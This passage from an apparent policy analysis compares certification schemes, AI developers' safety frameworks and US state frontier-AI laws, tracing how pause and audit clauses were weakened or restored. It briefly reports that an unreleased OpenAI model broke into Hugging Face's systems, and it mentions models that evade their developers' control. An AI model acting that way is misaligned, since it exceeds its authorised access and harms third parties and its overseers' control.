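Like Responsible Care, ISO 14001, the environmental management standard that many Canadian forestry companies preferred to stricter rules, sets no pollution limits. The main difference is that outside auditors must approve ISO 14001 certification. Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied nearly 3,700 facilities regulated under the US Clean Air Act and concluded that certified facilities complied with the law better than they would have without certification. *Covenants with weak swords*, a related analysis of more than 3,000 facilities, found that certified ones also reduced their emissions more.

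Both analyses accounted for each facility's past record and included a model of its decision to seek a certificate. This should remove much, but not all, of the selection bias. Suppose a new manager decides to clean up a plant and applies for ISO 14001 in the same year. The plant's past record would not show the manager's intentions, so the analysis could credit the certificate with improvements that would have happened anyway.

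*The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019) used an instrumental variable, something that makes certification more likely but should not affect pollution in any other way. It found that encouraging certification might reduce toxic releases at large US makers of transport equipment. An earlier draft of the paper lists four studies that found no relationship between certification and environmental performance, and suggests that some very dirty facilities seek the certificate to reduce public pressure and government inspections.

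Differences in how thoroughly companies implement the standard could explain part of this disagreement. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, compared facilities that held the same certificate and found that those that had implemented the standard thoroughly performed better environmentally than those that had done so superficially. The average effect across certified facilities can therefore be close to zero even if the standard works well for those that follow it.

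The studies reviewed here provide at least some good evidence that ISO 14001, which uses outside auditors, is beneficial, but none that Responsible Care was when it relied on self-assessment. This comparison favours outside audits if they are what distinguishes the two standards, but it is only suggestive because the studies cover different industries and use different methods.

Companies may also benefit from a certificate without becoming much safer. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, comparing those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar ones that did not. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and the survivors' sales, employment and wages grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

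Matching certified companies with similar uncertified ones removes differences in size or industry, but a company may seek ISO 9001 because it already expects to grow. Even if certification did cause the growth, that would mainly explain why companies keep buying it. An AI management standard could similarly spread because it helps companies win contracts, whether or not it prevents accidents.

### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

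Online trust seals are the clearest case of adverse selection. In the 2000s, websites could display a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy practices. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results*, compared certified sites with other sites, using ratings from a security company that had tested them for problems such as spam and unwanted software. About 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

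Edelman's explanation is that dubious sites had more to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's requirements were too lax to keep them out. The comparison does not show that the seal made websites worse. The Better Business Bureau screened applicants more carefully, and its seal did not have the same problem with dubious sites. Few visitors would have known how TRUSTe screened applicants, so an untrustworthy site did not need the tougher certifier that Lerner and Tirole's model predicts it would choose.

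For a visitor, the selection effect matters as much as the causal effect. A certificate can improve every company that obtains it and still be a warning sign, if those companies were bad enough to begin with.

### Cyber Essentials and the 92% figure

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations against common internet attacks. It has five technical parts: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on user access, and protection against malicious software. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire that an outside body reviews. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests its systems. Most requirements, such as installing fixes for serious flaws within 14 days, are both substantive and easy to check.

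Such and colleagues (2019), in *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, tested the controls themselves against 200 known vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet with widely available tools. They worked out that, on networks like those of small businesses, the controls would fully or partly block nearly all of these attacks. The analysis avoids selection bias because it compares the same network with and without the controls. But it assumes that a business has installed them properly, and it does not cover attackers who develop their own methods.

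Insurance claims offer evidence from real organisations. In October 2024, when the UK government published Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), the responsible minister said in a speech, published as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, that "we can now prove" the scheme improves security. The minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim on their insurance. *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024), by CyberSmart, a company that sells certification services, gives an earlier figure of 80% and explains that certified organisations were compared with those that had the same insurance policy but no certificate.

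Holding the policy constant is useful because policies differ in what they cover, but it does not make certified and uncertified firms alike. Suppose certification has no effect, and careful firms have a 0.5% chance of making a claim in a year while careless firms have a 5% chance. If 90% of certified firms and 20% of uncertified firms are careful, the certified group will still make 77% fewer claims per firm.

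Selection alone could produce a 92% gap only if careful firms made less than a twelfth as many claims as careless ones. That seems a large difference, so the certificate or the work needed to get it probably prevents some claims, but the true effect could be far below 92%. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in early 2024, out of more than five million that could have applied, so those with certificates could be unusually careful.

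The way organisations obtain the insurance may add to the gap. CyberSmart notes that many certification providers include it, often free. An organisation that receives a policy with its certificate may forget it has one after a small attack, while one that bought its policy separately may have done so because it expected to be attacked. Their claims would then differ even if the two suffered the same number of attacks.

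A mandate for a whole group of firms reduces this problem because the firms do not simply select themselves. One of Britain's largest wealth managers asked more than 2,800 partner businesses to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, and security incidents fell by about 80%, according to the *Cyber Essentials FAQs* from the NCSC, the UK's cyber security agency. But there was no comparison group, and companies often impose new rules after an unusually bad year, when incidents would probably have fallen anyway. The wealth manager could have learned much more by choosing half the firms at random to certify first.

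Specific controls may be more informative than a certificate. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, compares clients' answers to security questionnaires with their insurance claims. Clients that had "hardened" their systems, by switching off unneeded features and applying secure settings, were less than a fifth as likely to have had an incident as those that had not. Requiring a second proof of identity at login helped noticeably only if the company used it for all its sensitive data, remote access and administrator accounts. A questionnaire that records only whether a company has this control would not show the difference. Companies that harden their systems are probably careful in other ways too, so hardening may not explain all of the difference in incidents.

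### Rare failures and what researchers could measure instead

All these studies depended on harms being frequent. Gujarat's plants polluted every day, and British firms make enough insurance claims for researchers to compare two groups of firms. Catastrophic AI failures would be rare, so even a perfectly designed experiment could take too long to produce a result.

Suppose an audit halves a developer's yearly chance of a serious failure, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the reduction at the 5% significance level. The table uses a standard sample-size formula. The last column splits the twelve developers METR counted into two groups of six.

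| Yearly chance of failure without the audit | Developer-years needed in each group | Length of the experiment with six developers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 430 | 72 years |
| 1% | about 4,700 | 780 years |
| 0.1% | about 47,000 | 7,800 years |

A catastrophic accident had helped to bring about Responsible Care, but King and Lenox also could not learn much about a firm's performance from accidents, which were too rare. They measured routine emissions instead, though a plant could have low emissions and a high risk of explosion. Similarly, a study showing that audited AI developers have fewer privacy complaints would provide little evidence about whether they are less likely to cause a disaster.

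Researchers can sometimes study the conditions that make a disaster likely. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, weeks after auditors had certified it under SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Short and colleagues recount that locked emergency exits and barred windows, which clearly violated the standard, trapped some of the workers. An inspector can count locked exits in thousands of factories without waiting for a fire. But people know from many past factory fires that locked exits are deadly. Nobody has comparable experience of catastrophic AI failures, so it is less certain which conditions an auditor should count.

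Auditors' honesty is much easier to test. Suppose each of twelve developers reports 20 safety test results a year, and an independent team repeats a random 20% of the tests, or 48 in total. If auditors misreported 29% of results, as in Gujarat under the old rules, the team should find about 14 false results in the first year. A regulator could also assign auditors at random to half the developers and compare the two groups' errors within a few years, though with so few companies only a large difference would be detectable.

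AI test results would be harder to recheck than measurements of chimney smoke. Two honest teams can get different results from the same model if one is better at drawing out its abilities, so a mismatch would not always mean somebody had lied. The developer would also have to give the second team the same model version and the same access. Fixed tests would be the easiest to repeat.

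## Comparisons of AI developers' safety frameworks over time

Researchers can compare AI developers' safety frameworks clause by clause because the frameworks are public and dated. Developers' conduct is harder to study, since outsiders can seldom observe it and the most important failures are too rare to count. No common text has replaced these frameworks yet. The changes described here come from competing companies rewriting their own rules, so they show which clauses are weak before any consolidation begins.

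### Elements that most frameworks share

For its December 2025 edition, METR checked twelve developers' frameworks for nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability, such as board oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 |
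| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Stop conditions are less common than governance clauses, but still common. Six companies have both kinds, five have only one, and only Cohere has neither. Deployment safeguards are as widespread as accountability clauses, which suggests that companies commit to more than paperwork. Capability thresholds appeared in every policy METR studied for its first edition in 2024, but appear in only nine of the current twelve.

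The agreement among the frameworks is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the twelve probably started from the same model. METR introduced the concept of such a framework in 2023, and sixteen companies promised at Seoul to write one. The nine companies with capability thresholds therefore should not be counted as nine independent judgements that thresholds work. METR's table also records only whether an element is present. It lists xAI as having thresholds, although xAI's text describes thresholds and metrics that the company "may utilize".

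### Scores against the practice of other industries

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the same number of frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score 51%.

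| Dimension | Median score | Score if one company copied every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

The top scores were highest in governance, which Stelling and colleagues suggest may be because developers can borrow practices from other industries. Yet the typical company scored no better on governance than on safeguards. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks were therefore weak on both process and substance, even though process would have been fairly easy to add.

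Elsewhere, companies scored lowest on looking for risks that nobody had listed in advance, with most near zero. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition attached. For decisions as important as a pause, most companies used phrases like "may consider", and it was unclear who had the final say. Many of these clauses sound substantive, but auditors could not be expected to agree on them.

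The overall ceiling of 51% depends a good deal on how the four dimensions are weighted. It equals the plain average of their ceilings, which suggests that each dimension counts for a quarter of the score. If risk analysis counted as much as the other three together, the ceiling would be 43%. The benchmark comes from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study. But Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so anyone who disagrees can recalculate them.

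*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), by an Oxford-led group that included Campos, compared developers' frameworks with international risk management standards and found that the two had nearly opposite strengths. Developers' frameworks name particular dangers, set capability thresholds and say what triggers an evaluation, but they often don't explain why a threshold was chosen or what a test result implies about the likelihood and severity of harm. International standards require an organisation to justify such choices and to check whether its whole risk management system is adequate, but they are abstract, slow to change and written without the most advanced AI in mind.

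Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two. A good combination would require a developer both to have a threshold for, say, help with biological weapons and to justify it. Keeping the general duty to justify risk criteria but dropping the named threshold would be worse, because the result would constrain the developer less while looking more rigorous.

### Five developers, class by class

The next table sorts five developers' clauses into the classes of requirement introduced at the start. The column for Anthropic is based on its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and the one for OpenAI is based mainly on version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). The other three are based on METR's December 2025 edition.

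| Class | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and documents | A responsible officer, the board and a trust | A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders | Accountability clauses | Accountability clauses | Accountability clauses |
| Disclosure | Risk Report every three to six months | A separate public framework for legal duties | Publishes its framework | Publishes its framework | Publishes its framework |
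| Specified controls | Keep existing protections against weapons misuse, or stronger ones | "Robust and effective" safeguards | Weight security and deployment safeguards | Weight security and deployment safeguards | Weight security and deployment safeguards |
| Tests or risk limits | Thresholds, mostly in words | "High" and "Critical" capability levels, in words | "Critical Capability Levels" | Levels of help towards listed attack scenarios | Numerical benchmarks |
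| Stop conditions | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors | No release at High, and no unprotected development at Critical | Conditions for halting deployment and development | Stop development if a critical risk "cannot be mitigated" | Conditions for halting deployment only |

Meta's stop condition is the bluntest of the five, but it covers only cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Google DeepMind's framework also covers harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. As with forest certification, a single score does not show whether a framework is strict about a few topics or looser about many.

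### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has the longest public record of revisions. It issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. It explains most changes both on its updates page and in the policy's changelog. The earlier versions used "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards that a model needed once its abilities crossed a threshold.

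| Clause | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause training if safety procedures cannot keep up (2023) | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors (2026) | Weaker |
| Evaluation interval | Three months | Six months (2024) | Weaker |
| Safety buffer before a threshold | Sixfold | An informal estimate (2024) | Weaker |
| Controls for future models | Specific lists | Outcomes to reach (2024), then arguments to make (2026) | Weaker, though more flexible |
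| Theft by insiders | Exempts only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Exempts all sophisticated insiders (2025) | Weaker |
| Capability thresholds | None for AI research | Adds AI research (2024) and help to state weapons programmes (2025) | Stronger |
| Risk Reports | None | Every three to six months (2026) | Stronger |
| Outside review | No guaranteed review of Risk Reports | Guaranteed in some cases, with reviewers the trust approves (2026) | Stronger |
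| Staff who see the full Risk Report | All with regular clearance | At least 200 (July 2026) | Weaker |

Most of the losses are in controls, tests and stop conditions, and most of the gains are in disclosure and governance. The new capability thresholds are an exception, since they extended the policy to whole categories of danger it had not covered. Pessimists expect consolidation to produce this overall pattern, but these changes did not require any rival's consent.

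Several of the losses have good explanations. Nobody could measure the sixfold buffer reliably, and Anthropic found that a three-month interval pushed its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones. A company can defend each change separately and still end up with a much looser policy.

The insider exemption took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards. On 10 February 2026, the company wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research. Two weeks later it released version 3.0, the complete rewrite. It adjusted its definition of that threshold again in April and July.

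The timing of the changes may suggest that Anthropic loosens rules when they are about to apply, but people also tend to notice a rule's defects when they first try to apply it, and the April clarification followed readers' questions. Even under the July definition, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, judging by the progress it expected from future models. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), summarising the Financial Times, reported that the company had activated part of its policy.

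### A promise that depends on rivals

Anthropic's commitment to pause development changed most. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, under which the safety levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause if scaling outpaced safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the commitment, which applied regardless of what other companies did.

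Anthropic's current policy commits it to a delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can already make that argument. Anthropic must then delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

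If three companies are within a few months of each other and one is careless, neither situation applies, so Anthropic has promised no delay. This is arguably when a pause would be hardest for the company and when the public would most want somebody to slow down. The second situation also requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If five competitors each had an independent 70% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all five had them would be only about 17%.

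PC Gamer reports that version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework dropped explicit references to pausing. In April 2026, Anthropic revised the text to state that it may pause even when the framework doesn't require it. This revision does not add to Anthropic's obligations.

Anthropic describes a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the careless developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. The company acknowledges that this has not happened yet. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by the person who led the policy's rewrite, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy. Earlier versions had also warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression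 that it had made an irrevocable commitment.

According to Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and some now give no weight to any developer's promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz also asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

The main disagreement is over what a lone pause would achieve. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gave the example of a company that thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well under its own leadership and a 60% chance under anyone else's. That company would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. The arithmetic is right, but every developer can believe that it is the safe one. If they all do, none will stop, even if all would prefer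 to stop together. A promise that depends on what rivals do helps only if the rivals' safeguards are visible and someone makes a similar promise in return.

### OpenAI's levels and its exception

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, ruled out releasing any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking steps to reduce the danger, and a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

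The first of these changes is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model can do. A highly capable model with good safeguards might have passed under either version. The exception for rivals is a more serious loss, because it lets the least careful company lower the standard for the others. OpenAI attached conditions to this exception, including that it publicly acknowledge changing its requirements.

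OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the update had a sharper focus and stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, considered the new version better organised and much better on the danger of misaligned models inside the company. But the post said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

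In the update, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, saying it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz doubted this reasoning, noting that the old critical level described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their beliefs. Google DeepMind's framework still includes harmful manipulation.

OpenAI's critical level came into use in the summer of 2026. One of the company's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI could not rule out that another, Astra, had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards.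 In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and described stronger safeguards for its release.

The pause fits the framework's rule for critical models, which is fairly good evidence that a written level can affect what a company does, although the break-in might have led to the same pause without any framework. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, so its strictest level may change soon after its first use. In the same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

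### Whether any clause required Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The delay did not follow an incident or a credible concern about one, and StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that the company had acted "proactively".

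None of the written stop conditions seems to have required a delay. Anthropic had declared the threshold for automated research met, so a delay was at least possible under the policy. But the first condition requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, and Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second requires strong evidence that every relevant competitor already has good safeguards, which Amodei did not claim. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's recent measures as voluntary first steps that the company hopes to formalise over time.

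Anthropic weakened its pause commitment in February but still delayed training in November, which counts against the view that a company that drops a promise also stops doing what it promised. But the delay was voluntary, so it does not show that the weaker clause works. The 2025 wording would have required a delay if the safeguards fell short of the required level, whatever competitors were doing. Amodei described a new, higher standard, so it is unclear whether the safeguards fell short of the level required in 2025.

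How far the delay set Anthropic back is also disputed. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in such a close race. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) called the essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. Forecasters at Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Another LessWrong commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would use its computers for later stages during the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news.

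Amodei wants a stop condition that binds all developers. His essay proposes blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The proposal resembles the unilateral commitment that Anthropic dropped, and it fits the company's stated reason for dropping it. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

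### Promises and conduct

Scoring a framework's text measures what a company has promised rather than what it does. Stelling and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, along with the subjectivity of scoring. A company could raise its score by promising an internal audit it never carries out. It could also lose points by deleting a promise it still keeps, as Anthropic's delay illustrates.

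Counting the elements in a framework can also hide a weaker commitment. METR's December 2025 edition used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Version 3.4 would probably get the same marks for its halting conditions, even though its commitment to halt is weaker.

There is some evidence on whether developers kept their promises, though much of it comes from the companies themselves. In its 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported four lapses. Besides the late evaluations and the missing buffer, it had changed the tasks in one evaluation without updating the policy, and had left basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some tests. The last lapse is probably the most important, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking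 of compliance.

The policy's newer goals give outsiders more to check. Since February 2026, Anthropic has published a roadmap of safety goals with target dates, which it describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments". One goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal method that found ways past its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that, by the company's own assessment, it met this goal early, in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons safeguards since April.

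An independent study could list every promise in the twelve frameworks that has a date attached and look for public evidence that the company kept it. Reports and review deadlines would be easy to check. The more important promises, such as keeping a model's weights secure against a well-funded thief, leave little public evidence, so checking them would require access inside the companies.

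## What AI laws and formal standards have kept and dropped

A safety requirement is harder for a developer to change in a statute than in its own framework, because legislators have to agree. Between 2024 and 2026, lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois worked on closely related bills about the most advanced AI models. Later drafters borrowed from earlier texts, so comparing the bills shows which requirements were kept or dropped. Laws can also decide which framework prevails by giving legal benefits to companies that follow it, as the European Union and some US states have tried to do.

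California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a narrower bill, SB 53, a year later. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and replaced its contents in early 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

| Requirement | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No | No | No |
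| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Published framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Staff who manage serious risks | No | No | Stronger internal reporting |
| Annual independent audit | From 2026 | No | No | No | From 2028 |
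| Maximum fine (first, later) | 10%, 30% of the model's training compute cost | $1 million | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million, $3 million | $1 million, $3 million |

### California gives up the ban on risky releases

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047, 2024) mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to be able to completely shut down the model and any copies the developer controlled, and had to write a safety protocol describing when it would order a shutdown. The bill's main stop condition banned using or releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

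The bill gave courts some guidance on whether a developer had taken reasonable care, which made "unreasonable" less vague than it sounds. Courts could consider whether the developer's protocol was worse than those of developers with similar models, so the standard could have risen as the industry improved. The protocol also had to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it, and the developer had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. An outside auditor would have examined compliance every year.

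Legislators softened SB 1047 before they passed it. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a record of the bill's successive versions, shows that they replaced an annual certification under penalty of perjury with an ordinary signed statement. They also narrowed the ban from models that "can" cause critical harm to those that "will". But they moved the first audits up from 2028 to 2026.

Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill could give the public a false sense of security, ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous, and applied strict rules to even basic uses of large models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the follow-up bill, quotes his veto message at length. In the quoted passages, Newsom did not object that compliance would be hard to verify.

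The committee described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights. The conditions for halting development or release are not among them. SB 53 also lacks SB 1047's rule that outsiders must be able to check the protocol.

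Incident reporting survived from SB 1047 to SB 53 but became weaker. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of a theft of model weights if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. SB 53 counts a theft of weights as an incident only if it results in death or injury, and normally allows 15 days for the report. The committee lists the narrower definition among several changes that answered opponents' concerns. Other changes removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum fine from $10 million in an earlier draft to $1 million.

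Another of those changes deleted a requirement for independent audits. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows the deleted clause, which would have required annual audits from 2030, giving developers more than four years' notice. The requirement was mild, since the auditor would have assessed only whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol.

SB 53's maximum fines are also much lower than SB 1047's. SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of up to $100 million for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, if the model's training compute cost $1 billion. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework. But SB 53's fines also apply to failures that have hurt nobody, such as not publishing a required document.

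SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, so any stop condition in a framework can become a legal duty, and the attorney general can seek a fine for a breach. But a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the law doesn't forbid a weaker one. Companies also have a reason to keep firm promises in a separate voluntary document, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have such a document.

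### New York passes a ban and then removes it

The first version of RAISE, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), included annual independent audits and protection for employees who reported dangers. Legislators removed both before June 2025. The version the Senate then passed still banned developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required appropriate safeguards and test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The audits that legislators dropped would have been much easier to verify than the ban they kept.

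Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the resulting amendment in March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article with one close to California's. It drops the ban, the general duty to install safeguards and the rule on repeatable tests.

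According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York also moved closer to California's law by adopting the same revenue threshold and cutting its maximum fines by 90%. The June version let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, which could have blocked a release, but the new penalty clause authorizes only fines.

The amended act is stricter than California's law in a few places. It keeps the 72-hour deadline and requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic. It also creates an office to administer the law and makes large developers pay for it. Compared with the June version, it lowers the threshold for catastrophic harm from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50 and explicitly covers models that evade their developers' control.

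New York also now forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate an advanced model in the state without a current disclosure statement listing the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The act can therefore still bar a developer from operating, but this now depends on whether the developer has filed the statement and paid its share of the office's costs, whereas the earlier ban depended on how dangerous the model was.

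Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. A desire for uniformity may also have contributed. Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and developers that operate nationwide have good reason to prefer one set of definitions. Being first gave California's text an advantage, much as the models of network effects would predict.

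The California and New York legislatures both voted to ban unreasonably risky releases, but neither ban survived when the bill also needed the governor's consent. This fits the expectation that strict clauses are less likely to survive when more parties can reject them.

### Audits return in Illinois

Illinois's frontier AI law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) lists requirements for developers to report incidents within 72 hours and to regularly send a state agency summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

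The main addition in Illinois's law is an annual audit. A large developer must hire an independent third party to check its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law also sets rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

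California lost its audit requirement twice, first to a veto and then in a redraft, and New York dropped its own from RAISE before passing the bill. Illinois restored the requirement within a year of SB 53's signing. Consolidation may have made this easier, because Illinois could add one clause to a template that governors had already accepted. People in other states could also learn something about a developer from its Illinois audit.

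Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) interprets the law as a move from transparency to verification. This is fair, but the law's audits will verify less than SB 1047's would have. SB 1047's auditor would have checked compliance with all of a developer's duties, including the ban on releases that posed an unreasonable risk. The template Illinois adopted lets each developer set most of the requirements in its own framework, so a company with a lax framework could pass, as companies with weak control objectives could under SAS 70.

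The developer also hires the auditor. In Gujarat, where audited firms did the same, false reports were widespread. Illinois could reduce this risk as Gujarat did, by assigning auditors at random and rechecking their work.

### Laws that reward companies for following a framework

A law can favour a framework without making it compulsory. For example, it can offer a safe harbour, which protects companies from liability if they follow the framework. This protection is valuable even if few other companies use the framework, so it can lead a company to choose that framework over a more widely used rival.

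SB 53 contains a careful version of this idea. California's emergency services office may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's, but only if it is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. The office must withdraw its approval if this stops being true. New York's amended act has a similar clause and also requires developers to send the state copies of their federal reports. These clauses work like crosswalks with a minimum standard.

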